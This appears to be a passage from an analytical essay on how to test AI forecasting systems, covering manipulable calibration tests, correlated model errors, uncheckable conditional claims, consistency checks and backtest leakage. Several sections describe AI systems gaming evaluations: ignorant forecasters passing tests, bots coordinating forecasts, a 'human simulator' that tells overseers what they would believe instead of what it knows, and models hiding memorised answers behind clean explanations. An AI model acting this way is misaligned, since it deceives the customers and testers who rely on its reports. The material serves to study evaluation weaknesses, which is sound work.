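A tester usually doesn't know whether any of the forecasters is informed. *Manipulability of comparative tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) covers the worst case, in which none of them is. Each forecaster announces the probabilities of all future events before any data arrive, and the tester may compare the announcements in any way, provided that the test is unlikely to reject a forecaster who announces the true probabilities. The ignorant forecasters can still choose forecasts, independently of one another, that will probably pass whatever happens.

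For a record of fixed length and a finite list of permitted forecasts, a short argument shows how two ignorant forecasters, A and B, can both pass:

1. Hold B's randomised strategy fixed. The comparative test, together with B's dice, is now an ordinary test of A alone, and it still passes A if A is informed.
2. By Sandroni's theorem, A therefore has a strategy that probably passes on every sequence, given how B is playing.
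3. B likewise has a strategy that probably passes, given how A is playing.
4. A fixed-point theorem, the same one that John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria, guarantees a pair of strategies in which each works against the other.

Each forecaster randomizes independently, and they don't need to exchange messages. But they must use the two halves of the same pair of strategies, which would be easy for two copies of one program.

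This seems to contradict another theorem of Feinberg and Stewart's. They make cross-calibration stricter by using ranges that don't overlap even at the edges, so that 70% belongs to the range above it and not to the one below. If every forecaster is ignorant and they randomise independently, then no two of them have any chance of passing the strict test together, except on a small set of sequences. ("Small" has the topological meaning again.)

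Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem does not apply to the strict test, because the strict test sometimes rejects the true probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain rises towards 70% without ever reaching it. An informed forecaster correctly names the range from 60% to just under 70% every day. But the frequency of rain settles at exactly 70%, which belongs to the next range, so the informed forecaster fails. Ordinary cross-calibration would pass this forecaster, because it counts 70% as part of both ranges. For the same reason, it lets two forecasters who name neighbouring ranges both pass when the frequency falls exactly on the boundary. Feinberg and Stewart remove this leniency to catch impostors who would pass together, but their strict test then fails some informed forecasters.

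Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem can't cover every comparative test on records of unlimited length, because a tester could apply the test from *A nonmanipulable test* to each expert separately. That test is unlikely to reject the true probabilities, and ignorant forecasters can't be sure of passing it. No such test exists for records of fixed length, and a tester who refuses to risk failing informed forecasters can't rule out that all the forecasters who pass are ignorant.

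One ignorant forecaster can still pass even the strict test. Feinberg and Stewart point out that once the other forecasters' strategies are fixed, there is always a strategy that passes against them on every sequence. The only system left may therefore be just the one that best anticipated its competitors. And if ignorant forecasters can use the same random draws, they can act as a single forecaster and all pass.

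### How different the AI systems are

Comparing AI systems therefore works best if at least one is informed and they often disagree. Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament gives reason to doubt that they will often disagree. Among the outside bots whose makers responded to a Metaculus survey, the ten highest-placed all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in producing their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Most of these makers presumably saw themselves as competitors, but their bots had a large part in common.

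The bots also share some sources. The winning bot, the best open-source bot (which came eleventh) and nearly all of Metaculus's own leading bots used the same news service, AskNews. The maker of the open-source bot was aware of the problem and added xAI's model Grok because its forecasts correlated weakly with those of the other models.

The bots in the survey also used other models, so the overlap was partial. Metaculus found that a team of the two best bots beat the best one alone, that larger teams up to about ten did similarly well, and that still larger teams did worse. Shared errors could explain why the gains stop, but so could simple arithmetic. If all the bots are equally good and any two have errors with correlation r, the variance of the team's average error, relative to a single bot's, is

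r + (1 − r)/k

for a team of k. Whatever r is, a second bot provides half of the possible improvement and ten bots provide 90% of it. The later additions were also worse forecasters. The plateau is therefore weak evidence about how much the bots' errors overlap.

Researchers have directly measured the overlap in models' errors on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed about 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this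 Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If forecasting follows the same trend, systems will become less useful for checking one another as they improve.

Both papers relied mainly on questions with a known right answer, where a shared error is plainly a mistake, but forecasters can share an error through chance alone. If two forecasters correctly say 70% and the event doesn't happen, both are off by 70 points. Two perfectly informed forecasters would give identical probabilities, so their errors would have a correlation of 1. A high correlation between two systems' forecasting errors may therefore mean that both have the same blind spot or that both are close to the true probabilities.

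Outcomes can partly settle which it is. If two systems both say 70% on 200 questions and only 100 of the events happen, both fail the cross-calibration test. But when their forecasts match, that test is the same as ordinary calibration, which an ignorant forecaster can pass. Two systems that both say 50% every day, as the dishonest analyst did, will both pass. The likelihood comparison can't separate them either, because identical forecasts always score the same.

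Comparing near-copies is also very slow. If the forecasts of two bots built on GPT-5.4 typically differ by 2 percentage points, the earlier bound requires about 15,000 questions to tell an informed bot from an ignorant one. If their forecasts differ by 10 points on one question in ten and agree on the rest, it requires about 6,000.

### Systems trained separately

A tester can look for rivals built on different models. Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own with the same instructions but various models and search tools, and scored them against one another. The six best used models from four companies:

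| Model | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 (DeepSeek) | 7.2 | 3.8 to 10.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 6.9 | 2.8 to 11.0 |

The intervals overlap, so a tester can find rivals of similar skill from separate companies. But those rivals may still make the same mistakes. AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, and all six bots in the table got their news from AskNews, so they would all miss any story it missed.

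Metaculus also gave eleven bots the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups, and most of their scores were too close to tell apart. Here too, equally accurate bots could have made quite different forecasts on individual questions. The published averages don't show whether they did, but a tester with the individual forecasts could count how often two systems differ by 10 points or more.

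Two systems with different sources of information can also both fail cross-calibration without either being a fraud. The two experts who each saw one of the coins that determined the rain were perfectly calibrated alone, but it rained whenever both said 50%, so both fail the test. In such a case the client should combine the experts' forecasts rather than dismiss them.

### People and markets as rivals

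Human forecasters are likely to make different mistakes than language models do. Metaculus's contest between bots and professionals also met Feinberg and Stewart's condition that nobody sees a rival's current forecast. The ten professionals conferred, so they count as one rival.

The contest had far too few questions for cross-calibration. Sorting each team's forecasts into ten ranges gives 100 possible combinations, but only 63 of the 99 shared questions had yes-or-no answers. The likelihood comparison is possible, and Metaculus has in effect already made it, since its head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio that Al-Najjar and Weinstein use. The bots averaged −2.5 points on the yes-or-no questions, about −158 in total, so the professionals' forecasts made the actual set of outcomes about 4.8 times as probable as the bots' forecasts did. The professionals would win under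 Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test and get a rank of 83% under Kavaler and Smorodinsky's.

The 83% only compares the two teams' accuracy on 63 questions. To read it as the chance that the professionals knew the true probabilities, we would have to assume that exactly one team knew them, that each team was equally likely to be the one before we saw the results, and that the questions were independent. There is no good reason to think that either team knew the true probabilities.

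Prediction markets offer far more questions, and their prices come from many people with money at stake. But a market is a poor rival for a system that has seen the price, as the systems on ForecastBench have. Such a system can pass cross-calibration whenever the market does, just by repeating the price. To prevent this, the tester would have to record the system's forecast before it sees the price and keep it from finding the price online.

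Most of the evidence would then come from questions on which the system and the market clearly disagreed. If they differed by 10 points or more on one question in twenty, collecting 600 such disagreements would take 12,000 questions. The market may also become less independent of the system over time. Hedge funds already buy AI forecasts, and if they trade on them, the price used to check the system will partly reflect the system's own forecasts.

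Some traders also have inside information. Suppose public evidence supports a 30% chance that a minister will resign, but the price jumps to 95% because an aide has started to buy. If the minister resigns, a system that correctly said 30% on the public evidence falls behind the market by a factor of 3.2. Feinberg and Stewart's guarantee for informed forecasters doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that rivals know only past outcomes and past forecasts. The tester should therefore compare forecasts made well before any leak is likely.

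It is hardest to find a well-matched rival for a superhuman system. Beating human forecasters adds little evidence beyond its accuracy score. Its only equals may be other AI systems, quite possibly built on the same model.

### Coordination between systems

Feinberg and Stewart assume that ignorant forecasters don't coordinate their random choices. Two bots that call the same model may coordinate theirs without intending to deceive, because the same habits of reasoning lead them to the same number. Developers could also coordinate forecasts deliberately by running one program under two names. The agreement would look like confirmation to a tester who didn't know the forecasts shared a source.

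Feinberg and Stewart suggest that a tester might offer incentives against collusion, but don't say how. The tester could pay each system according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, minus the logarithm of the probability its rival gave. A system can't affect the second term, so it expects to earn the most by reporting its true belief. The two payments always add up to zero, so colluding systems can't make money from the tester, and either one can gain by breaking the agreement if it has a better forecast than the one they agreed on. Unlike a prize for first place, this scheme gives neither system a reason to exaggerate. But if one company owns both systems, its total payment is always zero, so the payments give the company no reason to prefer the honest system.

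## Claims that will never be checked, and questions about events that did not happen

A contest between rival systems still needs outcomes, and many of the claims that customers most want to rely on will never have one that anybody can use. They include:

- conditionals whose condition fails, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget, when the city then leaves the budget alone;
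- causal effects, such as whether voting for one party makes a recession more likely;
- distant events, such as anything that happens in 2100.

A customer can ask an AI forecasting system all of these questions today. Premise 5 limits the tester to the forecasts that the system announced as events unfolded, so the tester ignores the answers.

### Why these claims escape the score

Suppose a government asks an AI forecaster for the chance of a recession if it raises a tax and if it doesn't. The system gives 40% and 10%, and the government leaves the tax alone. Nobody will score the 40%, so a proper scoring rule doesn't reward honest reporting of it. An owner who dislikes the tax can make the system report any number, and an alarming one makes the government less likely to raise the tax, so the forecast is less likely to be scored.

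A government could fix this by sometimes choosing at random. It could choose the option it likes less with a probability of 1 in 20, and multiply the forecaster's score by 20 whenever it does. The expected penalty for a dishonest answer about that option would then be as large as if the government always scored the answer. Online shops already choose between page designs at random, but few governments would set taxes that way.

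Causal claims have a further problem, because a correct conditional forecast can give the wrong answer to the causal question. Astral Codex Ten uses the example of an election in which a bad economy helps the Democrats. To put numbers on it, suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before the election. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 30% of the time if it is good. Whoever wins, the economy will be bad the following year with a probability of 70% if it was bad before and 20% if it was good. The chance of a bad economy after a Democratic win is then

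(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 56%,

and after a Republican win it is 31%. A system that says 56% and 31% is perfectly accurate, but the winner has no effect on the economy at all.

Asking separately about each state of the earlier economy removes the illusion, since the two forecasts are then both 70% or both 20%. Ten such background facts have 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but manageable for a program. Astral Codex Ten reports at least one company trying something similar, but no study of how well it works. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs customers to a separate function when they control the condition. The method still depends on someone listing the right background facts, and no outcome will reveal which ones they left out.

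### Whether short-term accuracy carries over

The best evidence on conditional questions is what staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten in 2026. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the conditional ones. The staff expected gradual improvement. They thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions, and wouldn't guess whether the systems were ahead of an average intelligent person. This is a secondhand account of tests on older systems, but it shows that skill at one kind of question doesn't guarantee skill at another.

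The institute is also testing systems on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. A researcher can save a game, ask for a forecast, and play on from the same point many times. A hundred replays give the true probability of an event to within about 5 percentage points. To measure a causal effect, the researcher changes one thing in the saved game and replays both versions. Reliably detecting an effect of 10 percentage points takes about 390 replays of each version.

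The theorems don't apply to this test, because the tester no longer has to infer from one course of events whether the forecaster knows the data-generating process. The replays reveal the game's true probabilities. The experiments, which were still under way when Astral Codex Ten described them, can show how much accuracy a system loses in Freeciv as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal. But applying the result to tax policy requires assuming that the loss is about the same there.

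A good overall forecasting record can hide a bad one on a single subject, such as AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year.

Some experts attribute the misses to one large mistake rather than a faulty method. All AI capabilities tend to advance together, so someone who misjudges the general pace will miss on many questions at once. If the errors on twenty such questions have a correlation of 0.5, the twenty provide only about as much evidence as two independent questions, and two misses prove little. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from historical frequencies and adjusts slightly, fails in a field that moves this fast. We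 can't yet tell from the record which explanation is right. Until we can, a system's success with elections and oil prices gives us little reason to trust its forecast about AI in 2050.

Astral Codex Ten asked whether it would help to tell a system to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress. The institute's staff said the system then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what those views imply.

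There is almost no evidence on long-range forecasts. Astral Codex Ten mentions a single study of forecasts over 25 years, and its forecasters were human.

### Two systems with the same record

Even a system that knows the answer to an uncheckable question may not report it. In their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrate this difficulty with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show. Its builders train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They reward the reporter when its answers match what they conclude from the evidence.

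Training might produce a "direct translator", which reports what the system's own model of the vault implies, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person looking at the evidence would conclude. The two give the same answers as long as the evidence doesn't mislead people. But if a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways of training the reporter, and for each one they could describe a case in which the training might still produce a human simulator.

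Some forecasting questions are scored against outcomes, and the rest are judged by people. Suppose a system's evidence implies a 10% chance that a certain treaty would have prevented a past war, while most experts would find 40% convincing. A direct translator would answer 10%, and a human simulator would answer 40%. On questions that resolve, both systems give the same forecasts, because the judges will see what happened and only accurate answers will satisfy them in the long run.

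After 10,000 resolved questions, the two therefore have identical records. By Bayes' rule, the record doesn't change the odds that a customer has the direct translator, however long and accurate it is. This problem differs from that of slanted but calibrated forecasts, because a human simulator can be honest on every question that anyone scores. The problem can also arise without any wish to deceive. If a company trains its system on resolved questions and on experts' ratings of its long-range answers, the ratings reward it for agreeing with the experts.

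Nobody has shown that any forecasting system is a human simulator. But a customer who wants to rule this out needs evidence beyond the outcomes of past forecasts, most obviously the system's answers to other questions.

### Asking for the whole model

A forecaster announces ten forecasts over ten days of weather. If each day has two possible outcomes, a complete theory of those days contains 1,023 forecasts, one for each sequence of weather that might come before a forecast. If the tester demands all of them in advance, an ignorant forecaster has to make forecasts for 1,013 sequences that won't occur, and the tester can use those forecasts in the test.

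*Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2006) describes the first test that passes the truth and that no ignorant forecaster can manipulate. For each theory, the tester chooses a set of sequences that is certain to contain the actual weather if the theory is true, and that is small in the topological sense explained in the last section. The forecaster passes if the weather falls in the set. For a coin with a 70% chance of heads, the set could be all sequences in which the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 70%.

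Dekel and Feinberg prove that, under all but a small collection of processes, the weather has no chance of falling in such a set, so someone who announces one wrong theory is certain to fail under all those other processes. A forecaster who draws a theory at random can still manipulate some tests of this kind, but Dekel and Feinberg construct a test that no such forecaster can manipulate. Whatever odds the forecaster uses to draw a theory, it is certain to fail on uncountably many sequences.

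Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. *A nonmanipulable test* points out that if a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day, and it then stays dry on every third day and rains on all the others, nobody can work out whether the test rejects the forecaster.

Olszewski and Sandroni's own version, the global category test, avoids that assumption and comes with explicit instructions:

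1. The tester makes a numbered list of sequences such that any possible opening stretch of weather is the start of at least one of them. All the sequences that stay dry from some day on will do.
2. For each listed sequence, the tester works out from the forecaster's theory how many days the weather has to match it before a match that later breaks off becomes very improbable. For sequence number i, at strictness level k, this means a probability of at most 1/2^(k+i).
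3. The forecaster fails if the weather is not itself on the list but, at every strictness level, matches some listed sequence for at least the required number of days.

An informed forecaster fails with probability zero. At level k, the probabilities of the matches that count against it add up to at most 1/2^(k+1) + 1/2^(k+2) + ... = 1/2^k, which approaches zero as k grows.

An ignorant forecaster may draw its theory at random, and the length of match needed to defeat a theory varies from one theory to another. But for each listed sequence, some length is enough for almost all the theories the forecaster might draw. Weather that keeps matching listed sequences for that long will defeat practically any theory it draws. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that the sequences on which the forecaster is certain to fail form a topologically large set.

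A small example shows why the tester needs forecasts for histories that don't occur. Let sequence number 1 be dry weather forever. Forecasters A and B both give rain a 50% chance on each of the first six days. They disagree only about what follows six dry days, when A would still say 50% and B would say that it will never rain again. At level 5, the limit for sequence number 1 is 1/64. Under A's theory, the chance of a match that later breaks off falls to 1/64 after six dry days. Under B's theory, it falls to 1/64 after five, because B gives endless dry weather a 1/64 chance, which leaves 1/32 − 1/64 = 1/64 for matches of five days that break off. Suppose it stays dry for five days and rains on the sixth. The match then counts against B but not against A, although they made the same forecast every day.

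### What the whole model buys

Requiring a complete theory helps the tester very little when the record has a fixed length. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, prove that an ignorant forecaster can delay rejection for as many days as it chooses, whatever happens, under any test that passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. This includes Dekel and Feinberg's test and the global category test. A tester who stops at day 1,000 is in effect running a 1,000-day test, and the minimax argument works for complete theories just as it does for daily forecasts. However, the forecaster must choose the number of days beforehand and randomize with exactly the right odds, and no single strategy delays rejection forever.

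With unlimited time, an ignorant forecaster is certain to fail on a topologically large set of sequences, but that set can have probability zero. Suppose the forecaster believes that the true process is one of a million on a list, but doesn't know which. It can announce the average of all million. If that average were the true process, the global category test would reject it with probability zero. This probability is the average of the rejection probabilities under the million processes, and since none of those can be negative, they must all be zero. So the test rejects the forecaster with probability zero whichever process on the list is true. A suitably weighted average works for any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even one that includes every process a computer could simulate, though no computer may then be able to calculate the average.

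"A Nonmanipulable Test" doesn't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth, and it is "not confidently advocating" the use of its test. The test does deter a forecaster who judges every contract by its worst case. So if Premise 5 is false but Premise 1 holds, the argument for distrust loses its guarantee for endless records but keeps it for any record a customer will see.

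Real AI systems make the extra questions easy to ask. A person who has just estimated the chance of an election win will remember that answer when asked a related question, but a tester can give each question to a fresh copy of an AI system that has seen none of the others, and can reset the system and ask again. At the $8 that FutureSearch charged for its forecast about colds, all 1,023 forecasts for ten days would cost about $8,200. Twenty days would cost about $8.4 million, so in practice a tester has to ask only a sample of the questions. The sampled answers are most useful when compared with one another.

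### Consistency checks

Suppose a system puts the chance of event A at 30%, the chance of B if A happens at 50%, and the chance of both happening at 25%. The first two figures imply that the third should be 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. At least one of the three answers is therefore wrong, and the tester knows this without waiting for an outcome.

The size of the mistake can be expressed in money. Suppose the system will trade at its own odds. A trader sells it, for 25 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if both events happen. The trader then buys from it, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if B happens, with a refund if A doesn't. Finally the trader buys, for 15 cents, a ticket that pays 50 cents if A happens. The trader's profits in cents are:

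| What happens | Ticket on both | Ticket on B given A | Ticket on A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −75 | +50 | +35 | +10 |
| A without B | +25 | −50 | +35 | +10 |
| A doesn't happen | +25 | 0 | −15 | +10 |

The trader makes 10 cents whatever happens. The check works even if A never happens, so it can reveal flaws in a conditional forecast that will never be scored against an outcome. It works equally well for events in 2100.

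Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried this on two OpenAI models. They asked whether the chances of an event and its opposite added up to 100%, whether rewording a question changed the answer, and whether forecasts that can only move in one direction, such as the world record for 100 metres, did so. They also checked Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A. The table shows how often each model broke a rule badly:

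| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One direction only | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on all but the last check. Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complicated checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. But part of the difference comes from their scoring. They count a violation as bad if the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to more than 20 percentage points above or below 100%, whereas the two products that Bayes' rule equates need to differ by only more than 4 points.

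They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. On a board without pawns, rotating or mirroring the position doesn't change who should win. In 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than half a point, on a scale from −1 to 1, about 0.09% of the time. Deliberately looking for these failures found up to nine times more of them than random sampling. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the failures only by a factor of three to seven. A program that is superhuman on average can therefore still make occasional blunders that a beginner could spot, which matters to a customer relying on one answer.

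Consistency would be more useful if it also indicated accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared models' results on ten kinds of check with their Brier scores. Models that violated the rule in the example about A and B less often tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so that check was useless on the news questions. Some correlation is likely simply because better models are probably both more consistent and more accurate. But scores on a general knowledge test correlated less strongly with accuracy (0.55 and 0.38), so the better checks seem to add information about accuracy beyond general ability. The comparison included few models,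 and 0.92 is the highest of forty correlations, so it probably overstates how well consistency indicates accuracy.

Paleka and colleagues then adjusted a model's answers to related questions until nobody could profit from inconsistencies among them. The answers became more consistent on the checks they had used, but not on others, and the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate.

A system can easily give consistent forecasts without any knowledge of the events. One that gives 50% for everything passes the checks on opposites and on rewording. It fails the check on A and B, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, which may be why that check was more informative. But a system that treats all events as independent coin flips, and assigns 25% to any two together, passes that check too. Sandroni's ignorant forecaster would also pass. When it has to supply a whole theory, it draws one at random from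 the possible data-generating processes, all of which obey the laws of probability.

Making forecasts consistent can make an accurate one worse. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and a system correctly assigns 70% to the event but 50% to its opposite. The smallest adjustment that makes them add up to 100% gives 60% and 40%. The total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.02, but the forecast that was right is now 10 points too low.

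In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found a better way to reconcile the answers. They generated related questions for each original question and had a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 answer them all. They then trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind every answer and revise the answers together. On ForecastBench questions, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%.

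The comparisons show that making forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. Adjusting the numbers to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. An untrained language model that reconciled the answers also removed every violation, but made the score 4.0% worse. When the trained model couldn't see the reasoning, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the benefit apparently came from noticing which of the conflicting answers had the better argument. Some of the benefit may have come from extra computation, since averaging ten runs on the original question improved the score by 6.6%.

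This progress makes consistency less useful as a test, because once builders train their systems to pass the standard checks, a pass provides little evidence about the quality of the forecasts. Testers can respond by inventing new kinds of check and giving the questions to separate copies of the system, so that no supervising model can compare the answers first. This might also help expose a human simulator, since human opinions about distant events are often inconsistent and a system that reproduced them faithfully would reproduce their contradictions too. But a capable system could remove the contradictions from its judges' beliefs before reporting them, and no consistency check would distinguish the result from the truth.

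### Replaying the past

A tester who can't wait until 2050 to score a forecast could pretend it is still 2000, ask a system about the next 25 years, and score the answers today. Researchers call this backtesting. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming AI had matched superforecasters relied on it, and casts doubt on their conclusions because answers can leak into such tests.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the choice of questions can give answers away. Suppose a backtest in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The tester can score it because the Queen has died, but a yes could not have been settled until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A system that realises it is being scored in 2025 can therefore infer that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the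 questions in one published set had this kind of flaw, and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid it by using only questions whose answers would be known by the day of the test, whatever they turned out to be.

Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for pages about Wuhan from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. The pages themselves may have been old, but the search engine's ranking reflected what happened later. Filtering out pages dated after the cutoff doesn't remove this kind of hint.

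The largest leak is the model's own memory. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models could set that memory aside when told to, using about 470 questions from Metaculus tournaments. Some questions had resolved before any of the models' training data ended, and the rest resolved after all of it did. The models did better on the older questions. Telling them to use only what anyone could have known before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics.

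The newer questions might have been harder, so Li, Wang and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, which resolved in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose data ended in September. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data, so DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions very probably came from having some of the answers in its data.

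Models trained specifically to reason had the larger gaps, even though 98.8% of their explanations made no reference to later events. A reader who checked only the explanations would have concluded that these models had followed the instruction.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) found much less leakage. They gave four Claude models the text of up to 3,000 Polymarket questions, with no search and no instruction to forget. Scores on questions from before and after the end of the training data differed by only about 0.03, and the models did slightly worse on the older ones. The two results are compatible if models have memorized famous events but not obscure ones. Heavily traded questions became relatively harder for the Claude models once the answers lay beyond their training data, which is some sign of this. A backtest on obscure markets may therefore be fairly free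 of leakage, while one on wars and elections, which customers care about more, is not.

The clean way to replay 25 years would be to train a model only on text written before 2000 and let it search only text from that period, so that it couldn't remember or look up what came next. Such a model would have far less text to learn from than current systems do, so its score might be weak evidence of how well they forecast. The test would also cover only one 25-year period, in which a few events, such as the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic, each determined the answers to many questions.
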